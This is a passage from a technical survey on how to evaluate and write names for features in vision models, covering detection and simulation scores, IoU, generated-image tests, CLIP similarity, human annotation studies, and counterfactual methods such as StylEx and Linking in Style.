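Meissen and colleagues use up to 100 active and 100 inactive images per feature. If the judge finds "eyeglasses" in 80 of 100 active images and 20 of 100 inactive ones, F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80. For the broader name "something worn on the face", the judge says yes to 95 active and 60 inactive images, so F1 is 190 / (190 + 60 + 5), or about 0.75. The two scores are close even though the broader name is wrong for most of the inactive images. A judge who says yes to every image would get 0.67.

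Meissen and colleagues don't say which version of F1 they use. They state that 0.5 corresponds to random performance, but this doesn't identify the version, because tossing a coin for each image also gives about 0.5 with the formula above. An example in their appendix shows that they don't use ordinary F1. For the name "Old Wooden Interior Background", they report a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43. Ordinary F1 always lies between precision and recall, and here it would be 0.64.

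The three figures are consistent with each other if each is the average of two values, one for "present" and one for "absent". For example, suppose the judge said yes to 9 of the 100 active images and to none of the inactive ones. F1 would be 0.17 for "present" and 0.69 for "absent", which average 0.43. The averages for precision and recall also match the reported figures.

| | Yes, active images | Yes, inactive images | Ordinary F1 | Averaged F1 |
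|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eyeglasses" | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Something worn on the face" | 95 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Always yes | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The averaged version is better for balanced sets because it separates the two names more clearly and does not reward answering yes to everything.

To validate the score, Meissen and colleagues used computer-generated faces with 14 known attributes, such as eyeglasses, beards and closed eyes. They trained a linear classifier for each attribute on the activations of DINOv3 and treated its direction as if an algorithm had discovered it. GPT-4.1 proposed a name after seeing images with and without the concept, and also acted as the judge. The names it generated from real images in the dataset scored 85.2% on average. Names generated from counterfactual pairs, which ideally differ only in the concept,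 scored 87.5%, and the true names scored 88.2%. The true names scored below 100% partly because the classifiers' directions did not match the attributes perfectly.

This is good evidence that correct names get high scores, but weaker evidence about whether nearly correct names get lower ones. The 85.2% average included the names "Dark/Black Lipstick" for red lipstick and "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" for dark hair. Scores for deliberately wrong names would have made the validation more informative.

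Names that are too broad for a rare feature can also score well on balanced sets. The previous section mentioned a feature that is active on the shadows of dogs. Suppose it is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs, and another 500 show dogs without activating it. The name "dog" is true of all 100 active images and of only about 5 in a random sample of 100 inactive ones, so ordinary F1 on this balanced set is about 0.98. On the full set of 10,000, F1 would be only about 0.29.

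Including difficult negatives, such as dogs without visible shadows, partly remedies this. *AtomEx* (2026) shows their value in a related setting, where a simple model imitates a classifier's decisions. For the class "beagle", the simple model wrongly accepted about 7% of images from closely related classes but only 0.2% of other negatives. If beagles appeared in one image in 1,000, only about 9% of the images it accepted would be ones the classifier also called beagles.

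A wrong name can also score well because it describes something that usually accompanies the concept. Meissen and colleagues estimate the effect as

F1 ≈ c × φ

where φ is the F1 with which the feature tracks its true concept, and c is the probability that the wrong name applies when the true one does, which they assume is the same in the other direction. Suppose a feature tracks basketball jerseys with φ = 0.95, and jerseys and balls appear together often enough to make c = 0.9. The name "basketball" would then score about 0.86. A feature that really did track basketballs, but less accurately, could get the same score. Pictures of balls without jerseys would help to tell the two cases apart.

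### The simulation score

The detection score treats a barely active feature and a strongly active one alike. The simulation score uses the actual strengths. A simulator predicts from the name how strongly each image will activate the feature, and researchers calculate the correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / (n σₐ σₛ)

Here n is the number of images, ā and s̄ are the averages, and σₐ and σₛ are the standard deviations. The result is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.

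Oikarinen and Weng brought this score from language models to vision. Their simulator is SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, which they calibrated to estimate the probability that a name applies to an image. Suppose four images have activations of 9, 3, 0 and 0, and the simulator estimates probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The simulator correctly identifies which images contain the concept, so a judge giving the same answers as yes or no would get a perfect detection score. The correlation is only 0.82 because the name does not explain why the first image activates the feature three times as strongly as the second.

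Oikarinen and Weng recommend using one model to write the names and another to simulate the activations, because a bad name can get a high score if both steps make the same error about a word's meaning. Meissen and colleagues' validation used GPT-4.1 for both steps, so the same concern applies.

The choice of test images also matters. To save money, researchers working on language models often combine top examples with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passed both label tests on a uniform sample. When half the images came from the 0.2% with the strongest activations, however, correlation often did not fall for names that were too broad. Paulo and colleagues found that names based only on top examples were precise but missed many weaker activations. Testing those names only on other top examples would have hidden this failure.

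Labelling every image by hand is expensive and error-prone. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people check one name against a whole dataset would cost about $600. The study's raters were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept occurs in 50 of 50,000 images, one rater would correctly mark about 43 of them and mistakenly mark nearly 6,500 others. The researchers cut the cost about 150-fold by focusing on the images that affect the correlation most and by combining the raters' answers with an estimate of how likely the concept was to be present.

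### Overlap between regions

A name can fit an image without describing the part that activates the feature. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this by calculating the simulation score for individual image patches.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* uses a simulator built for this task, because GPT-4o could describe images but not locate objects in them precisely enough.

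A simpler measure is intersection over union (IoU), the score that Huang and colleagues used to compare SegDiscover's maps with annotations. Here N is the set of patches that the name picks out and F the set on which the feature is active:

IoU = |N ∩ F| / |N ∪ F|

If a name matches 40 image patches, the feature is active on 20, and 15 patches are in both groups, IoU is 15 / (40 + 20 − 15) = 0.33. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* uses a segmentation model to mark the region that matches the name, then averages IoU over the feature's five most strongly activating test images. This score can reveal a wrong name, such as "bird perched on a branch" for a feature that is active on the branches.

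But the average IoU over top images is a weak test of whether a name is too broad. In a photograph of a dog, the names "dog", "pet" and "animal" all pick out the same region, so they get the same IoU. The score also works badly for concepts with no outline that a segmentation model could draw, such as "nighttime outdoor lighting", one of the names in Meissen and colleagues' study.

IoU can also compare sets of whole images, and then F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). In the "eyeglasses" example, IoU is 80 / 120 = 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. The two scores rank names in the same order if they are computed on the same images, but IoU is lower for values between 0 and 1.

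### Generated images

Searching a dataset for images that match an unusual name can be difficult. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed generating the images instead. Their method gives the name to a text-to-image model, records how strongly the resulting pictures activate the feature, and compares them with a control set of ordinary photographs. It uses two scores:

AUC = fraction of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation

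MAD = (average for generated images − average for controls) / standard deviation of the controls

AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one generated image and one control, in which the generated image has the higher activation. With 50 generated images and 1,000 controls there are 50,000 pairs, and if the generated image has the higher activation in 49,000 of them, AUC is 0.98. Chance would produce an AUC of 0.5. MAD, the mean activation difference, also shows how large the gap is between activations for generated images and controls.

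Kopf and colleagues tested the method on 50 output neurons, whose correct names are the classes they stand for. In the classifier ResNet18, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for randomly chosen names. Three other classifiers gave similar results. This shows that the score can reject an unrelated name, which is fairly easy compared with telling "coffee mug" from "cup".

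The main weakness of testing names on generated images is that a name can score well even if it is too narrow. If a feature responds to all dogs, pictures generated from "poodle" will activate it strongly, so "poodle" may score as well as "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generated images alone. One solution they suggest is to measure precision on generated images and recall on real ones, and combine the two into an F1 score.

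A name can also score low because the image generator depicts it poorly. Kopf and colleagues found that names such as "white areas" were hard to turn into suitable pictures, and a specialised concept may be missing from the generator's training data.

Some naming methods have an advantage because they resemble the test. INVERT chooses names by maximising AUC, and Kopf and colleagues warn that this may have raised its AUC in their comparison. *LINE* (2026) generates images while searching for a name and then evaluates the result with CoSy, which also generates images, so quirks of image generators could influence both steps.

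### CLIP similarity as a shortcut

CLIP can compare a name with the highly activating images directly. If t is the vector for the name and v₁ to vₖ are the vectors for the k top images, often masked to show only the active region, the score is

CLIP score = (1/k) Σ cos(t, vᵢ)

This is fast and needs no judge, generated images or negatives. But without negatives, it cannot show whether the name also fits images on which the feature is inactive. "Dog" could score well for the dog-shadow feature if the mask is loose enough to include part of the animal. The scores are also hard to interpret. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, the averages for three naming methods and two models all fell between 0.186 and 0.199. CLIP similarity is useful for discarding poor candidates, but a good score is weak evidence that a name is faithful.

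### Fixing the details in advance

Choosing a score leaves many details open, and they can affect the result considerably. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs trained on two language models, varying the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices caused more variation in the scores than the type of SAE did.

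Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tested, but it was still unreliable for individual features. They measured reliability as the share of variation that reflects lasting differences between features, and considered 0.75 or more good. When they drew new examples, detection's reliability was only 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other. When they reworded the explanations instead, it was 0.82 and 0.93. Most of this instability was not visible in average scores. The study used text, so the figures may differ for images, but the results are a good reason to compare all candidate names for a feature on the same examples.

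Before naming starts, researchers should therefore write down:

- which images they will reserve for the test, and how they will sample them
- how strong an activation must be to count as active
- which difficult negatives they will include
- which judge and prompt they will use
- which version of the score they will calculate, and what counts as a pass

The pass mark must allow for sampling error. With 100 active and 100 inactive images, a name with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so its measured accuracy could easily fall between 74% and 86%. If the pass mark were 75%, the name could fail by chance. Using 400 images of each kind would halve the standard error but require four times as many judgements.

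## Naming concepts by hand

Once researchers have chosen the test, an annotator looks at pictures of what a feature responds to and proposes a name, which can be a word or a short description. The annotator may be one of the researchers or a paid participant on an online platform.

### What annotators see and write

Annotators usually work from one or more of these materials:

- highly activating images, typically nine or ten photographs
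- heat maps that mark where in each photograph the feature is active
- an optimised image, which a program makes by adjusting the pixels until the feature is as active as possible
- before-and-after pairs, where the second image is the first one moved along a direction

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) combined photographs, heat maps and an optimised image to study SAE features from six vision models. In one experiment, participants wrote a one-sentence description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. The instructions warned them that the feature need not concern the main object in the image. About 440 people took part for $2.95 each. The researchers excluded those who did badly in the practice trials, failed an attention check or took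 an unusual amount of time, which left 377 people and about 13,400 answers.

Free text is hard to score, so in many studies people choose between images instead. This tests whether they have understood the examples, but it doesn't produce a name for the concept.

### Photographs or optimised images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared natural images with feature visualizations as explanations of units in InceptionV1. A unit here is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activates the unit, so guessing would be right half the time.

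With photographs as examples, the 10 participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time. With optimised images they were right 82% of the time, and without any examples they were close to chance. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of examples:

| Examples shown | Photographs | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
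| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

People familiar with neural networks did no better than the others, although only a large difference would show up among 23 people. Units with clear object parts or shapes seemed easier, while the difficult ones often had varied examples with no obvious theme. Some participants called the optimised images exhausting to understand.

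These results support using photographs by default. An optimised image may still help when two properties always occur together in photographs, but this experiment did not test that.

### Are newer models easier to interpret?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task on 767 units from nine models. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images.

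For all nine models, people were correct about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, which again worked better than optimised images. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with optimised images it dropped almost to chance. The examples had not changed, so people had learned what the extreme images look like but little about the unit's ordinary behaviour. A name based on those examples is likely to describe the extreme images better than it describes that ordinary behaviour.

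Even the scores on the easy task overstate how well people understood the units. Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking. These carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have been right 50% of the time. Instead, they reached 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because they could often work out the answer from the weakly activating examples alone. For instance, if those examples all show corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice, whatever the unit responds to. In the original study, ResNet50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 26 points above, so ViT-B/32 ranks higher by this measure.

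Clicking on a location leaves nothing to eliminate. Colin and colleagues score each click by how the heat map's value at that point ranks among all the pixels, and rescale the result so that the average activation counts as 0.5. Suppose the average activation lies at the 70th percentile of the pixels and someone clicks on a pixel at the 94th. The score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.90

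The researchers measured agreement by using a language model to turn each feature's descriptions into vectors and averaging the cosine similarities between the vectors. The table gives the location scores as percentages.

| Model | Trained on | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
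| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Researchers now tend to use the four models trained without class labels, and all four scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. This is the best current evidence that newer vision models are no easier to interpret, because it uses SAE features instead of single neurons and avoids the flaw in the older task. Accuracy on standard benchmarks did not predict the scores, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

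People did better on models whose features are active in small, well-defined regions. Across the six models, their performance had a correlation of 0.91 with the location score. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found no reliable one, so concentrated activity may be better for predicting which models have features that are easy to name than for predicting which individual features are easy to name.

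### Recognising a concept and describing it

Someone may sort new images correctly without being able to say what the images have in common. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) measured these two abilities separately in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. They took 3,000 clusters of ImageNet photographs from each of two networks trained without labels, SeLa and MoCo.

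In the recognition test, participants saw 10 images from a cluster and chose which of two new images belonged with them. In the description test, different participants chose between the same two images using a short written description instead of the 10 examples. Each cluster had 20 questions per test, and three people answered each question. In total, 25,829 people took part.

The researchers grouped the clusters by purity, which is 1 if all the images in a cluster share an ImageNet label and lower if the labels are mixed. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the groups. In the last column, the wrong image came from the most similar other cluster instead of a random one.

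| Clusters | 10 examples | Written description | 10 examples, similar wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 55.3 |
| SeLa, purity 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 71.8 |
| SeLa, purity 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 72.2 |
| MoCo, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 56.8 |
| MoCo, purity 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| MoCo, purity 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0 | 95.6 | Not tested |

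People recognised most clusters of medium purity almost perfectly, so a concept can be clear even if it matches no ImageNet label. For example, one cluster showed babies, but its most common label was "bassinet".

In MoCo's least pure clusters, people scored 11.5 points lower with the descriptions than with the examples. Laina and colleagues observe that a description of a mixed cluster may cover only some of its images. In SeLa's least pure clusters, people did better with the descriptions. A phrase such as "low quality photo" can tell people what to look for when the 10 examples all show different subjects.

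Even a correct name can fail if the reader doesn't know the word. The descriptions of the ImageNet classes were just the class names, and they did 3.4 points worse than examples. One of the 20 names was "admiral", which ImageNet uses for a butterfly, so some participants may have been looking for a naval officer.

Running both tests helps locate a problem. If people recognise a concept from examples but the description fails, someone else should try to describe it. If both fail, the cluster probably has no single meaning, and trying again to name it would waste time.

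The last column is harder to interpret. The networks had split 1,000 ImageNet classes into 3,000 clusters, so the similar wrong image often showed the same concept as the right one. A low score in this column may mean that two clusters are duplicates and should share a name.

### Describing what changed

For image generators, the annotator can compare two versions of the same picture. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to build a vocabulary for a BigGAN generator trained on photographs of places.

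They started from 64 random latent codes and looked for 20 directions for each, 1,280 in total. A random direction tends to change everything at once, so they chose most of the directions to change a particular layer's activations as little as possible, which keeps much of the scene intact. They applied every direction to four types of scene (cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets), producing 5,120 pairs of images. For each pair, one online worker described how the scene had changed in one or two sentences. At 6 cents each, the descriptions cost about $307 before platform fees.

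A typical answer mentions several changes at once, such as added snow, an electric blue sky, eerie dark clouds and a colder look. A program cleaned the answers in four steps:

1. Correct simple spelling mistakes.
2. Reduce words to their dictionary form, so that "clouds" becomes "cloud".
3. Remove words such as "image" and "scene", and the name of the scene type.
4. Find phrases that describe a decrease, such as "less green", and assign the word to the opposite direction.

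The answer about the snow became "snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold". The program kept "electric" and "blue" as separate words, which loses some of the meaning. The answers contained 2,800 different terms, and 1,372 of them occurred more than once.

To find a direction for each word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that an annotated direction is roughly the sum of the directions of its words. They minimised

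‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

Each row of D is an annotated direction. The matching row of W has a 1 for each word in the annotator's answer and a 0 for every other word, and each row of E is the unknown direction for one word. The second term keeps these directions short, mainly for words with little evidence. Suppose one annotator wrote "snow" for the direction (1, 0) and another wrote "snow, dark" for (1, 1). Without the second term, "snow" gets (1, 0) and "dark" gets (0, 1), although neither annotator described a change in darkness alone.

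The researchers then tested the words on new people. Each participant saw an image and four altered versions, and chose the version that matched a given word. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Among the 20 most frequent terms for each scene type, accuracy was 79% for colours and other attributes, 64% for objects, and 47% for terms describing size, position or angle. In kitchens, everyone recognised "blue", but only 13% of the answers for "table" were right. When the researchers applied a word's direction to a type of scene it had not come from, average accuracy fell to 39%.

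They also compared their directions with GANSpace and with random directions, using 600 directions of each kind and 10 descriptions per direction. BLEU measures how many words and phrases the descriptions share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning. Higher scores are better for both.

| Directions | Different words used | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 3,156 | 7.17 | 0.393 |
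| GANSpace | 2,975 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Random | 2,316 | 8.86 | 0.375 |

Annotators of the new directions agreed more in meaning, but less in wording, than annotators of the other directions. The differences are small, and agreement was higher for random directions than for GANSpace directions on both measures, so the comparison is weak evidence about which directions are easiest to name. It is still a reason not to measure agreement by exact wording, because two people can describe the same change as "darker" and "less light".

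Some directions are not worth describing. In the SeFa study by Shen and Zhou, the counts of obvious and of meaningful directions were both between 9 and 15 out of 50 for the lowest layers of all five generators. For the highest layers, the paper's table lists 47 obvious and 50 meaningful directions for cats, but 15 obvious and 36 meaningful ones for street scenes. These labels may be swapped, since a change that people barely notice can hardly be meaningful. A swap would make almost no difference for the lowest layers, where a quick yes-or-no question would save annotators from trying to describe at least 35 of the 50 directions.

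### Combining several answers

One person's answer may be careless or idiosyncratic, so researchers often collect several. Yes-or-no answers are the easiest to combine. Oikarinen and colleagues compared three ways of deciding whether an image contains a named concept: averaging the answers, taking a majority vote, and applying Bayes' rule. If m people answer and k of them say yes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the concept is present as

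p(1 − e)ᵏeᵐ⁻ᵏ / [p(1 − e)ᵏeᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − p)eᵏ(1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

Here e is the rate at which people make mistakes, and p is the probability, before anyone answers, that the concept is present. With the measured error rate of 13% and a concept that occurs in 1% of images, two people who both say yes raise the probability to only 31%, though a majority vote would count the concept as present. If SigLIP had already estimated the probability at 50%, the same two answers would raise it to 98%.

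Using SigLIP's estimates in this way cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy to about a fifth. With a budget of roughly $0.70 per name, one or two people per image worked best, because the money was better spent on more images. However, the formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If two people misunderstand "admiral" in the same way, the formula gives their agreement too much weight.

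For free-text descriptions, researchers can instead group synonyms and take the most common answer, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, or compare the descriptions as vectors. Laina and colleagues used vectors to summarise machine-written captions. For each cluster, they picked the caption closest on average to the cluster's other captions and furthest from those of other clusters. The same rule could pick the most typical of several human descriptions, and unlike averaging, it always returns a sentence somebody wrote.

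Low agreement between people is also a good reason to look at a feature again before accepting any of its proposed names. High agreement is weaker evidence that a name is right, since several people can make the same mistake. Laina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For SeLa's least pure clusters, alpha was 0.33 when people worked from examples and 0.64 when they worked from a description. For clusters with a purity above 0.5, it was at least 0.87 in both cases.

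### Common mistakes

Annotators are likely to name the most conspicuous object, such as a dog instead of its shadow. Machine captions show the same tendency. Laina and colleagues found one cluster that seemed to be about felt, which their captioning system called "tennis ball", and another that seemed to be about black circles, which it called "cup of coffee".

Heat maps should help because they direct attention to the active region. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) offers some support. For each of 15 features, its 32 participants saw five photographs with heat maps and chose the best label for the highlighted regions. They preferred labels from a method that uses the location of the activity to labels from CLIP-Dissect, which matches whole images to words. The other options were a random label and "none of the above". However, the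 question favoured the location-based labels, and every participant saw heat maps, so the study doesn't measure how much heat maps improve the names that people write themselves.

Before-and-after pairs also reduce the problem, because an annotator has little reason to mention the dog if it looks the same in both images. The user studies of StylEx rely on this too. People can still overlook a change that matters, as they did with a bias in a study of driving scenes.

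Annotators can also mistakenly invent a common feature, because nine photographs nearly always share something and people asked for a description will usually supply one. Their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. Confidence correlated only weakly with agreement (0.30) and with how well CLIP matched the description to the active regions (0.34).

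Annotators are less likely to settle on a false pattern if they see more examples and some weakly activating images, because each image can rule out a candidate name. Photographs with moderate activations are also important, because people who had studied only the extremes did badly on them. Annotators also need a way to say that they see no pattern. Researchers could include a few sets of unrelated images and record how often people name a pattern in them anyway.

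Annotators also disagree about the level of detail. One writes "volleyball", another "sport" and a third "beach volleyball", and all three may be true of every example. SeLa had separate clusters for indoor and beach volleyball, and for portraits and full-body views of snow leopards. The label "volleyball" would fit both volleyball clusters without distinguishing them.

When a cluster could be named either "sport" or "beach volleyball", showing annotators images from the most similar other cluster and asking what is different is more useful than collecting more answers. A majority may prefer the broader word even if the narrower one is more accurate. Random images that do not activate the concept don't help annotators choose, because a photograph of a kitchen fits neither name. Fine distinctions, such as dog breeds or signs of disease, may also require a specialist, because most people do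 not know the right word.

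## Measuring what changes in the image when a concept is turned up or down

Ten photographs of red fire engines in streets cannot show whether a feature stands for red, trucks, ladders or streets. One photograph may be enough if a program can redraw it with the feature turned up or down. Suppose the paint fades to pink while the ladder and the street stay as they were. The feature then probably stands for red. The ladder and the street are still in the picture, but they are the same in both versions, so they drop out of the comparison:

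change = value in the altered image − value in the original

The value can be anything that a program can measure, such as the area of the ladder or the brightness of the paint.

Varying one concept at a time rules out most of the properties that merely accompany it in photographs, but not those that the generator changes along with it. Shen and Zhou's direction for eyeglasses, for example, also changed the apparent gender. If most of the glasses in a generator's training images are on older faces, it may add wrinkles along with the glasses. In that case, comparing more pairs of images would not separate the two.

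### StylEx: training a generator to suit the classifier

A generator that learns from ordinary photographs may never learn to draw the details that a particular classifier uses. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, therefore brought the classifier into the generator's training. Their system, StylEx, has an encoder that compresses a photograph x into a vector, and a generator that redraws the photograph from this vector and the classifier's output for x. Inside the generator, these inputs become a long list of numbers called style coordinates, and each coordinate tends to control one visible property. The training minimises

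L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The first term rewards realistic images, the second keeps the generator's behaviour smooth, and the third penalises differences between the photograph and its copy. The last term compares the classifier's outputs for the two images and is zero if the outputs match. If the classifier gives a leaf a 90% probability of being sick but gives the copy only 50%, this term is 0.51. It therefore penalises a copy that looks right but has lost a few small brown spots.

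A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that matter to the classifier. For the class "dog", it works like this:

1. Take photographs that the classifier does not label "dog".
2. Move each style coordinate up and down, redraw every photograph, and record how much the dog score changes.
3. Average the changes over the photographs, ignoring any coordinate that raises the dog score in both directions.
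4. Keep the coordinate with the largest average effect, and set aside the photographs on which it had a large effect by itself.
5. Repeat with the remaining photographs until none are left or the list is long enough.

For a classifier of cats and dogs, the resulting pairs showed mouths opening, ears folding and pupils changing shape. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, warn that the method explains the classifier, not reality. An open mouth raises the dog score because of what the classifier learned from its training photographs, regardless of whether real dogs open their mouths more than cats do.

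The same search can explain the classification of an individual image. For one leaf classified as sick, no single change reversed the result, but three changes together did.

### What people saw in the StylEx images

Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Each participant saw two animations of one attribute, then picked which of two more animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. The comparison method used an ordinary StyleGAN2 generator and chose the coordinates whose values differed most between the classifier's labels.

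They also measured how often changing at most ten attributes could reverse the classifier's answer, using 1,000 images per classifier. The last column below shows the results for AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Correct answers, StylEx | Correct answers, comparison method | Images reversed, StylEx | Images reversed, generator trained without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
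| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | Not tested | Not tested | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Retinal disease | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

On leaf images, people recognised the comparison method's attributes almost as well as StylEx's, but changing the comparison method's attributes reversed the classifier's prediction on only 14.6% of images. An attribute can therefore be easy to see and name but have little effect on the classifier's predictions.

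Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, presumably because any good face generator can draw glasses and grey hair. But for retinas, the generator trained without the classifier drew only healthy eyes, so none of its attributes could change the diagnosis. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 attributes to reverse the classification of 94% of the images.

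Other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one StylEx coordinate, all the descriptions shared a word. For example, everyone used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. With the comparison method, all the descriptions shared a word for fewer than half of the coordinates.

### Two attempts to reproduce StylEx

Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt StylEx in different software and loaded the original model's weights into it. AttFind found the same top four attributes for the age classifier: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. They also repeated both user studies with 30 people each. Participants matched the animations correctly 94% of the time for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, close to the original results. However, the age animations came from the original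 researchers, so the 97.8% result confirms what people see in those animations but doesn't test the rebuilt system.

Participants agreed less about words than in the original study. Over 90% wrote "mustache" for one change, and about 90% wrote the most common word for each of three others ("eyebrow", "glass" and "ear"). For four more changes, between 70% and 77% wrote the most common word. Agreement was lowest for a change in skin colour, where 37% wrote "bright", and for another change, where 30% wrote "tooth". One person's name for such an animation is therefore usually, but not always, the name others would give.

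Van de Geijn and colleagues could not test whether training with the classifier helps, and they had no models for the other classifiers. The original training took about a week on eight GPUs, and Lang and colleagues could not release the training code. A smaller version, trained on handwritten digits, sometimes stopped improving partway through training.

Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title, did train their own models, on three datasets with smaller images. In their study of 54 people, they found that people could identify the attributes "to a certain degree", and that the attributes were distinct and could reverse the classifier's answers. They worked with poorer images, so their results can't be compared directly with the original numbers. They also found that the generated images became less realistic as more attributes changed at once, which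 is another reason to vary one concept at a time.

### Linking a classifier to a generator that already exists

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier, and a person still has to watch the animations. This is manageable for ten attributes, but ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in the layer before its output, which would take 68 hours to watch at two minutes each. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) replaces most of this watching with measurements. It also uses an existing generator, StyleGAN-XL, which can generate images of every ImageNet class from a single latent space.

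They generated 5,000 images for each of several classes. For each image they kept the latent code w, passed the image through ResNet-50, and recorded the 2,048 activations as a vector r. They then used linear regression to predict the code from the activations:

w̃ = Mr + b

M is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of constants. A researcher can see what a unit represents by changing its entry in r, calculating the new code, and generating the image. Raising unit k by an amount δ moves the code by δ times the k-th column of M, whatever the starting image. The regression thus gives every unit its own direction in the generator's latent space. GANSpace and SeFa also find such directions, but theirs are not connected to a classifier.

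When Wehrheim and colleagues sent an image through the classifier, the linear regression and the generator, the result looked very similar to the original, even though the two networks were trained for different purposes. They also found that both networks' spaces separate ImageNet classes about equally well, and that images close together in one space tend to be close together in the other. In their supplement, they report that small neural networks did no better than the regression for ResNet-50, but did better for DenseNet-201, a classifier with a larger final layer.

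The altered image shows what the regression associates with a unit, which may not be exactly what activates it. One way to check is to pass the altered image back through the classifier and see whether the unit has become more active. Wehrheim and colleagues passed the altered images back to measure the effect on the predicted class.

### Separating local changes from movement of the whole image

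Turning up a unit can move or enlarge the whole animal, which changes almost every pixel. Wehrheim and colleagues deal with this using PUMP, a program that finds matching points in two images without labels. They use the matches to calculate the shift, rotation and scaling that best align the altered image with the original. They then align the images, run PUMP again, and draw the remaining movements as arrows.

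Suppose a dog's body moves 10 pixels to the right, and the tip of its ear moves 10 pixels to the right and 6 pixels up. Alignment removes the shared 10-pixel movement to the right. The only long arrows left are at the ear, and they point up.

For a longer sequence of images, they align the last image to the one before it, then both to the one before that, and so on back to the start. Each step is small, which makes it easier for PUMP than aligning the first and last images directly.

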